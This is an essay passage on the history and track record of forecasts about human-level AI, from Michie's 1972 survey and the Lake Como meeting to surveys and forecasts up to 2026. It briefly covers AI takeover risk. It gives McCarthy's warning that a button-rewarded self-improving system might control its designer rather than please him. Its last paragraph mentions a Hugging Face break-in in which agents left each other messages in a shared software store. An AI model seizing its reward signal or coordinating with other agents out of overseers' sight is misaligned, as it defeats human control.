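
Most respondents expected human culture to benefit, but nearly half of those who answered the question about takeover saw at least a substantial risk of losing control to machines. These views are compatible, because a risk can be substantial even when a good result is more likely.

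It is hard to tell how worried the respondents were, because nobody asked them for probabilities, and people might disagree about whether a 5% risk is substantial or negligible. The takeover question also gave no period, and respondents may have imagined very different kinds of takeover, from a machine dictatorship to computers that run the economy well. Nobody asked how sure they were of their dates either.

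Little is known about how the 67 were chosen or how many others declined. People who thought human-level machines were impossible had less reason to work in the field, so the sample may have left out many sceptics. Michie presented the results only as samples of subjective opinion and wrote that there was no objective basis for forecasting.

The research group AI Impacts, which summarised the poll in *Michie Survey*, could not tell whether Michie had run it himself. Powell, who studied his papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, says that he distributed it. She found the questionnaire he had used at a June 1972 meeting, and its questions match the published ones. He gave attendees one copy on the first day and another on the last, but Powell does not report whether anyone's answers changed.

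### Five days on Lake Como

Michie organised the meeting at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. It ran from June 11 to 15, after nearly two years of letters about funding.

Ten men took part. Michie, John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Peter Landin and Alan Robinson came from universities, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". McCarthy was at Stanford by then, not at MIT as Powell has it, and wrote to Michie about the meeting on Stanford letterhead that April.

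William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, was a psychologist who worked at Strathclyde University, and Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference. But Olson counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

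Michie first planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it took place the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". A discussion of responsibility is about what researchers ought to do, while people can study implications without deciding to do anything. The new title also covered good effects, whereas in April 1971 Michie had written only about threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect.

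Green's outline lists about as many benefits as risks. The group hoped that machines would enlarge ordinary citizens' mental lives, help artists, composers and writers, and contribute enormously to science. In *Nature*, Michie added that automated factories might bring back the variety of handmade goods, and that hobbyists might publish their own writings or build their own houses.

The risks included loss of freedom, loss of control over complex systems, and help for "political megalomaniacs". The group considered guarding against such people by having the state monitor and control access to large databases. This might stop a private conspirator, but it would be little use against a megalomaniac who already ran the state. The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

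At the end, everyone signed a joint conclusion that computer science and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The group proposed no action.

### McCarthy's case for waiting

McCarthy had doubted that the meeting would be useful. His letter to Michie of April 21, which survives in SAILDART (1972), an archive of computer files from the Stanford laboratory, sets out the position he planned to take. His main argument went roughly as follows:

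1. It is probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. This may take five years or five hundred, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made.
2. Such programs are unlikely to want freedom or power, since somebody would have to make a deliberate effort to give them human motives. It is easier and better to have them advise people on how to reach their goals.
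3. When researchers understand intelligence well enough to build it, they will know much more about the consequences of different policies. They can also ask the machine.
4. So policy on human-level machines can wait.

The third step depends on how researchers build the machines. McCarthy wanted them to understand intelligence first and then program it. He warned that the alternative, a system that improves itself in ways people don't understand, might be dangerous without precautions. If its designer rewarded it by pressing a button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. He thought the attempts of 1972 were too primitive for this to matter.

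Today's neural networks are closer to the approach McCarthy warned about than to the one he preferred, since developers don't fully understand what the networks learn. Developers could therefore build a very capable machine and still know too little about its consequences, which undermines McCarthy's reason for waiting. Asking the machine for advice has the same weakness as Good's plan to let the first ultraintelligent machine explain how to control it.

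McCarthy's near-term forecast was more accurate. He expected AI based on the knowledge of 1972 to affect society less than home terminals and the information systems connected to them, and he was right for several decades.

Powell also quotes McCarthy as saying it was "too early to speculate", but her source is a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, not the archives. On the same page, Boden wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend, which Powell shows is wrong. The quotation also fits badly with McCarthy's SAILDART letter, in which he wondered whether humanity would be motivated to occupy the whole galaxy. He was happy to speculate but thought it was too early to make policy.

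### Michie's audits and lessons

Michie was more willing to propose safeguards. In his *Nature* article, he described city dwellers who depended on computer networks for their telephones, electricity, police, banks and hospitals, and could no longer fully understand or control them. He suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

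Michie's proposals were useful whether machines took 5 years or 500 to reach human level, because an auditor can test whether a hospital's software treats patients properly without knowing when that will happen. But they were only suggestions, and he did not say who should carry out the audits or what should happen to a program that failed.

After the meeting, Michie asked for £4,000 to study the subject for two more years, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little interest. He tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but never found enough money and participants. He increasingly looked outside his field, inviting the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He also proposed an Edinburgh course that covered social effects, with the 1973 study of hypothetical products as its only preliminary reading.

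Despite his concern, Michie did not oppose the research. He rejected Weizenbaum's 1976 book because he believed that reason, knowledge and technology did more good than harm.

### The Lighthill report

While Michie was preparing the meeting, the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, was reviewing his research. It had asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI, which it published with comments from other scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

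Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw respectable though often disappointing progress in advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about the third part, "building robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. By this he meant building machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought there was no case for treating AI as a single field unless there were good reasons for this work.

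Lighthill had spent only two months on the subject and called his report a highly personal view. McCarthy noted in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that Lighthill named many researchers he had consulted but cited none of their papers. The council may not have been neutral either. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that it had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite a strong one. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

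The report badly damaged British academics' confidence in AI for almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The effect was much weaker in the United States, where Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

### Was "too early" an excuse?

Powell argues that the group was disingenuous in claiming it was too early to act. In her view, they put off acting because of threats to funding and their own political expectations. She points out that they were willing to forecast machine intelligence up to fifty years ahead, and that Michie added benefits to the programme as Lighthill's review threatened his funding.

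The dates fit her account fairly well.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1971 | Michie describes a meeting about threats |
| September 1971 | Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, writes to Lighthill |
| February 1972 | Lighthill writes to Michie, who says days later that Lighthill should "be for us" or "get with it" |
| June 1972 | The group at Villa Serbelloni discusses benefits as well as threats |
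| July 1972 | Lighthill completes his report |
| August 1972 | Michie writes a response to it |

Powell goes further and says that when Michie set the final agenda, he already knew that Lighthill's report would move money away from his research. The dates don't establish this, because the report is dated a month after the meeting. Michie may well have guessed, though, since Lighthill had consulted him, along with McCarthy, Green and Robinson.

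Fear for his funding would explain why Michie wanted a list of benefits, since it would help him answer a critic who called his research useless. That fear explains the group's decision not to act less well. Only Michie and Landin worked at British universities, so the Lighthill report can't have worried someone at IBM or Mitsubishi nearly as much. Michie had the most to lose, yet he pursued the subject longest. Talk of a takeover also wasn't an obvious threat to his grants, since Lighthill had complained that the machines could do too little.

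A simpler explanation is that the group lacked evidence. In the poll, 42% of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years, and McCarthy's longest estimate was a hundred times his shortest. People can list dangers without knowing which rules would prevent them. Rules written for the logic-based programs of 1972 might not have applied to neural networks.

But this explanation works only for human-level machines. The group agreed that ordinary computers were already changing society, and it had discussed controlling access to databases. It was not too early to act on those issues. Sweden passed a national law on computer files about people in 1973, the year after the meeting, and the ten researchers could have recommended such a law.

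Powell is therefore right that the group postponed more than it had to. "Disingenuous" is harder to justify, because it implies the participants did not believe what they signed. McCarthy gave the same reasons in a private letter seven weeks before the meeting, which suggests he, at least, was sincere. Powell says more research is needed on how faith in their work and worries about funding affected each participant.

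### The list of risks after 54 years

Powell thinks many of the group's predictions came true, and mentions fierce competition, programs that nobody can explain and software that predicts reoffending. The table compares the six risks she quotes from Green's outline with later events.

| Risk discussed in 1972 | What has happened since | How far it came true |
|---|---|---|
| People lose freedom as machines take over decisions | Australia's automated "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients before it ended in 2019 | In some places |
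| People lose control of systems they can't understand | American share prices crashed and largely recovered within about half an hour in May 2010, and regulators took months to explain why | In short episodes |
| Autonomous networks that run cities disregard human values | Software controls traffic lights and power supplies, but mostly in separate systems that people supervise | Hardly at all |
| Machines help political megalomaniacs | A European court found in 2023 that Russian police had used face recognition to find a man who protested alone in the Moscow metro | Yes, under authoritarian governments |
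| Democracies become tyrannical through better detection, persuasion and coercion | Police in several democracies scan crowds for wanted faces, though courts and voters can still restrict them | Partly for detection; the effect of persuasion is disputed |
| Countries compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence | The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 | Yes |

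This is a good record, but the risks were broad and had no dates, so they were hard to get wrong. As Powell notes, researchers largely abandoned the methods of 1972, and several of the harms came from neural networks instead. The forecasts still held because they concerned what machines would be used for, such as watching people or making decisions about them, rather than how the machines would work.

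The group was waiting for machine intelligence to develop, but some of the dangers it had listed did not require anything close to human-level intelligence. Robodebt, for example, mainly spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported, which a computer of 1972 could have done.

Some of the benefits have also arrived. Writers and composers use computers every day, and anyone can publish online, but few hobbyists build their own houses. The six risks omit unemployment and military danger, both of which Michie had named in April 1971.

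## Predicting when human-level machines will arrive

The median respondent to the 1972 poll expected human-level machines in about fifty years. A few well-known researchers made the forecasts from that era that people still quote, and most of those forecasts gave earlier dates. Muehlhauser tracked down their original wording.

| Forecaster | Key words | Date implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
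| Simon, 1957 | Machines will solve a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | None, only "a visible future" | Not by 2001, when he died |
| Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | No such machine |
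| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | No such machine |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | By 2000 | No such machine |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 | No such machine |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | By 2016, when he died | No such machine, though he wrote only "may" |
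| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1992 to 1997 | Many compartments remained |
| McCarthy, 1977 | "I believe it'll take five to 500 years" | 1982 to 2477 | Still open |

In 1959, I. J. Good expected his machine to arrive in about 20 years, but he changed his estimate to 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970.

McCarthy's forecast covers five centuries, so it has not yet been proved wrong. Muehlhauser found no source for it before 1977, but McCarthy gave the same range in his April 1972 letter to Michie. He explained the range in a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme that would probably produce it by a given time.

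*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes this as the difference between grind and insight. A project that needs only grind, meaning work and money, is fairly easy to schedule, but one that needs insight is not. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and nobody can say when they will succeed. If human-level machines require several such insights, McCarthy's range was about as narrow as anyone could justify.

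### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years (1973 to 1978) there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

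Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later told an interviewer that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

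Minsky may still have said something of the sort. Three years earlier, he had expected the problem to be substantially solved within a generation. He recalled in the 1990s that he had shared McCarthy's caution, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of this dates from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast by Minsky, and his 1967 statement is a better guide to how optimistic he was.

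### What went wrong

Simon's chess forecast was off by 30 years, but the larger mistake was treating chess as a measure of general intelligence, as Newell, Good and many of their colleagues tended to do. They could have noticed that some brilliant chess players are unremarkable at everything else. The computer that eventually won did so largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method that doesn't help a machine with tasks such as understanding a newspaper.

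Early demonstrations also failed to scale. Many programs solved problems by trying combinations of steps. With ten possible steps at each stage, a three-step problem has 1,000 combinations, but a ten-step problem has 10 billion. The computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's laboratory in 1974 and found it growing very fast. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, researchers had found that their methods didn't seem to work on larger problems.

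The third mistake was to underestimate how hard perception and common sense are. Armstrong and colleagues trace it to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, whose organisers thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Their optimism was understandable. The organisers included some of the best-qualified people in the world, and computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could manage, so it seemed that things every child can do would be easier still.

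Seeing, moving and understanding speech take far more computing than arithmetic does, but people find them easy because the brain does most of the work unconsciously. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had about 9 kilobytes of memory. Anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. As late as 1961, Minsky considered it possible that IBM's next model, the 704, could match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A good smartphone of 2015 was nearly three million times faster.

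### Dreyfus and other sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw much of this at the time. In 1965 he wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which argued roughly as follows:

1. AI research keeps repeating a pattern of quick early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty.
2. People understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects by using context, and by processes they are not aware of.
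3. Computers work in a very different way, by following explicit instructions.
4. So early successes are no reason to expect the same methods to reach human level.

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions astoundingly prescient, especially for someone with no background in computing. Muehlhauser found that Dreyfus's criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that the researchers who replied to him often misrepresented him.

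Dreyfus often wrote as if no digital computer could do these things. Muehlhauser reads him as meaning computers programmed in the style of the 1960s, and he was right about those. The broader claim was wrong, because language models run on digital computers and cope well with ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus was also too dismissive of chess programs, and lost a game to one from MIT in 1967.

The right critic was harder to identify at the time than in hindsight. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI, arguing that a theorem in logic ruled out intelligent machines. Muehlhauser found the book so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters. A reader in 1965 would have had to work out that Dreyfus deserved more attention than Taube, and more than Simon and Minsky, who knew far more about computers.

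Experts in the 1960s disagreed about when human-level machines would arrive, though people now mostly remember the optimists. Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory and helped to organise the Dartmouth meeting, was more credible than they were. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns might require a new type of computer in which no single component did anything easy to describe, which is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all.

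### Always about twenty years away

Nine famous statements are a poor sample, so Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a much larger one. Two researchers at MIRI had searched the internet for predictions about AI and found 257 from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala turned each of the 95 into a single year for human-level AI and compared it with the year the prediction was made.

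More than a third of the forecasts were for 15 to 25 years ahead. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, so experts disagreed with each other about as much as amateurs did. The two researchers tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

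The predicted date for human-level AI has receded as time passed, whereas forecasts should have converged on a date if forecasters had been learning. Armstrong and colleagues think this is due to the nature of the task. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but people predicting when human-level AI will arrive may have to wait decades.

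In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander offers a less flattering explanation. He cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Such a date is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by the time it arrives.

Muehlhauser doubts that the collection shows how people in general make forecasts. He sorted 65 forecasts from it by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser also lists 29 others, which would bring the total to 75 and the share down to 61%, so one of his counts must be wrong.)

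People who read the same mailing list influence each other, so the 65 forecasts represent far fewer than 65 independent opinions. MIRI also had close links to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, and a search among machine-learning researchers might have produced different dates. But those circles do not fully explain the pattern, because Good's forecasts of 20, 16 and 24 years fit it well, and he made them decades before the mailing lists existed.

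### Whom surveys ask

A survey can avoid some of this bias, because the people who answer did not volunteer a prediction. But the result still depends heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since Dartmouth, 123 people answered a question about how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

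Only six or seven years later, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040. Their definition was less demanding than matching every aspect of human intelligence, but their respondents were also a different kind of group. Of the 170, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and people who work on it probably tend to think it possible. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 were leading AI researchers. Their median answer was 2050.

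### All tasks and all occupations

The AI Impacts surveys are much larger and have a clearer rule for choosing whom to invite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. This differs slightly from the median year but serves the same purpose.

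Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. The estimates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, yet it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, with 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

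Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to go.
- People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
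- Some may have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, despite the instructions.

The second possibility seems especially plausible to me as an explanation for such a large gap, because people can easily say that machines will do "every task" without picturing any particular task.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought human-level machines had a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers averaged 17 years ahead. The other half estimated the chance of arrival within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the headline date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

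Alexander concludes that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Someone who has spent a career on computer vision may never have thought about when machines will do every job. The surveys are still useful for tracking how opinion changes when the wording stays the same, but a single date from one of them is a very rough estimate.

### Forecasts as of October 2026

AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the forecast date has moved earlier, to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The team invited 19,874 researchers, of whom about 10% replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The respondents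 also answered before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more up-to-date panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with the public. In spring 2026 the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), with even odds some years later.

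Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of people on the accuracy of their forecasts, has two popular questions on general AI. In the easier one, a single system has to pass an American college entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. In the harder one, it has to answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require it to pass a Turing test. In July 2026 the forecasters expected a system to meet the easier standard in August 2028 and the harder one in October 2032.

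| Forecast | What machines must do | Condition | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | None stated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 |
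| Metaculus, easier question, July 2026 | Pass a Turing test and a few set tests | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question, July 2026 | Pass a Turing test, expert questions and a Lego test | None | 2032 |

The 70 years between the earliest and latest dates come partly from the definitions.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts more on a model than on polls. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adds assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. Its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, has machines overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027. In April 2026, three of the project's forecasters, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

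A much simpler calculation shows how sensitive such forecasts are. In May 2026, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. From there, it takes 5.8 doublings to reach a month of work (about 167 hours) and 9.3 to reach a year (about 2,000 hours).

| Length of software task | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
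| One month of work | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year of work | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The dates differ by up to three and a half years, even though every cell assumes that the trend continues. Forecasting a date also requires choosing which length of task counts as human level. The trend covers only software.

Opinions varied widely in a newer poll of 103 AI researchers, which the news site Cybernews conducted in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have thought both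 that AGI exists or will within five years and that it requires a breakthrough. They apparently expect the breakthrough soon or did not think hard about whether their answers were consistent. The sample is too small to put much weight on.

Company leaders have generally given earlier dates than the survey respondents. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which by most definitions did not happen.

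### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Expert panels have mostly erred by predicting milestones too late. Alexander graded the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 on 32 specific milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. By 2023 the 2016 panel had done very well, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. The 2022 panel had nine results, all for milestones that machines reached sooner than it expected. ChatGPT came out about three months after that survey closed and met five of the milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

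This comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 panel. Its earliest date for any milestone was 2024, so in 2023 none of its forecasts could yet have proved too optimistic. But the panel had given eight of the 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If its ranges had been right, only about three should ever have come that early.

Some of the largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected a machine to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard American student competition, in 2051, and the 2022 panel said 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. Respondents in 2023 thought it would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result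 on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, the forecast will have been more than twenty years too late.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions with clear answers and found that experienced forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but had overestimated growth in supercomputing and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, he found no bias in either direction. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI, since many of the supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations. Still, the results suggest that people who were surprised by benchmark scores did not necessarily underestimate everything else AI would affect.

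### Whether past errors justify a correction

Correcting today's forecasts for these mistakes gives very different dates depending on which mistake is used. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he expected. Multiplying the 18 years in the latest AI Impacts survey by four would move the date for all tasks from 2042 to 2096. But the 2022 panel expected some milestones to take at least 16 times as long as they did. Dividing the 18 years by 16 gives early 2026, which has already passed.

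It makes no sense to average the two corrections, because they come from different kinds of forecast. The early researchers were predicting when machines would match all of human intelligence, using methods that the field later largely abandoned. The recent panels expected machines to take longer than they did on particular tasks, mostly ones that need only a computer. Both errors could easily happen again together. Machines might master most tasks sooner than expected but take much longer on the last few, and a standard that requires *every* task would not be met until then.

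A better argument for an earlier date is that forecasts have been moving earlier. The AI Impacts date for all tasks went from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters use the available evidence well, their dates should move later about as often as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that they react too slowly. But there have been only three moves, and most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also reports that the date given by a small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change could have been chance.

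The record therefore suggests that forecasts for tasks a computer can do and check should probably be somewhat earlier than the panels say. For the full standard, including physical work, it gives no good reason to move the middle date much, but it makes a strong case for wider ranges on both sides. Someone who starts from 2042 should treat both the early 2030s and the next century as serious possibilities.

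Shorter-range forecasts could eventually provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks a survey in which people predicted AI progress one year ahead, and a new round is under way for 2026. Forecasters who take part every year get the regular feedback that Armstrong and colleagues found missing. However, someone could predict next year's benchmarks very well and still have little idea when machines will be able to do every human job.

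## Why the consequences are harder to predict than the date

A date is a single number, and forecasters who agree on a definition of human-level machine intelligence can check it later. The consequences have no fixed list of possible answers, and nobody can give a probability to an effect they haven't thought of. Human-level machines also can't be more likely to have cut wages by 2050 than to have arrived by then, so a forecast of that effect is uncertain about both the date and the effect itself.

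The details of the consequences are harder to predict than the broad effects. The experts of 1973 were better at predicting products than dates, and the group at Villa Serbelloni named several dangers that later became real, even though nobody there knew how the machines would work.

### What people can know about a cleverer agent

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was willing to forecast a date but thought the consequences were out of reach. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded". He argued roughly as follows:

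1. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster.
2. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals.
3. These machines would create still more intelligent ones, each in less time than the last.
4. The rules by which people extrapolate from the past would then stop working.

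Vinge had met the problem as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, quotes his memory of proposing a story about a human with amplified intelligence to the editor John Campbell, who replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Like Samuel with his draughts program, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't know its moves in advance, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would play to win, and had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone.

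Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. The observer would make the same predictions for a program that picks one of the 20 at random, yet would expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. Chess ratings quantify this kind of confidence. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and this estimate doesn't require predicting either player's moves.

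Anyone can predict that a much stronger chess player will win, because everybody knows what counts as winning. Outside a game, even a machine's developers may not know what it is aiming for. Many people and organisations are also involved, and they can change the rules and can all gain or all lose. Very capable machines would probably achieve much of what they aimed for, which is a good reason to expect a large effect, but nobody can work out what that effect would be without knowing the aims.

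Nick Bostrom objected to Vinge on similar grounds. In *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he called unpredictability "a very strong claim", because it means nobody could find out about the world after the singularity, however hard they tried. People would then have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to. Bostrom thought some things were predictable, for instance that competing machines would follow economic incentives in some respects. He also suggested that the builders' values would largely determine the outcome, unless somebody made a serious mistake.

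*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects mailing-list responses to Vinge's argument from the same month. Hal Finney discussed the comparison between people facing such machines and insects facing people. He pointed out that butterflies don't understand people but keep away from large animals, which is often the right thing to do. This is a fair point about everyday encounters, but a butterfly's instincts don't help when people spray a field with insecticide or build on it, and those are the human actions that matter most to butterflies.

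By 1998 Vinge had weakened his claim to say only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found this hard to object to, but nine days later he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is very close to the claim that human-level machines would transform civilisation in ways nobody can describe, so Vinge's argument adds less to that claim than his language suggests.

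The argument also applies more strongly to some machines than to others. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that runs much faster from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. People could probably guess a lot about what a faster human mind would do, since they know what large groups of people achieve over long periods.

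### Gregory's horse-drawn buses

Vinge's argument applies only to machines cleverer than people. Richard Gregory, the psychologist who discussed machine judges, gave a reason that applies to any technology. In his 1971 paper "Social implications of intelligent machines", which Powell summarises, Gregory wrote that "important effects arise from completely unnoticed origins". His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led to poor housing in valleys that were difficult to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill.

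The likely connection is that buses let people live further from their work, so builders could use land that few had wanted before. Each step is easy to understand afterwards. A bus company could have predicted longer journeys to work, and an engineer could have warned about the drains, but neither had any reason to ask the other. Someone at the time could still have predicted that cheap transport would make cities spread, though not the illness.

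The break-in at Hugging Face also began somewhere obscure, in the shared software store where agents started leaving each other messages. Anyone listing the dangers of a hacking test beforehand could easily have left it out.

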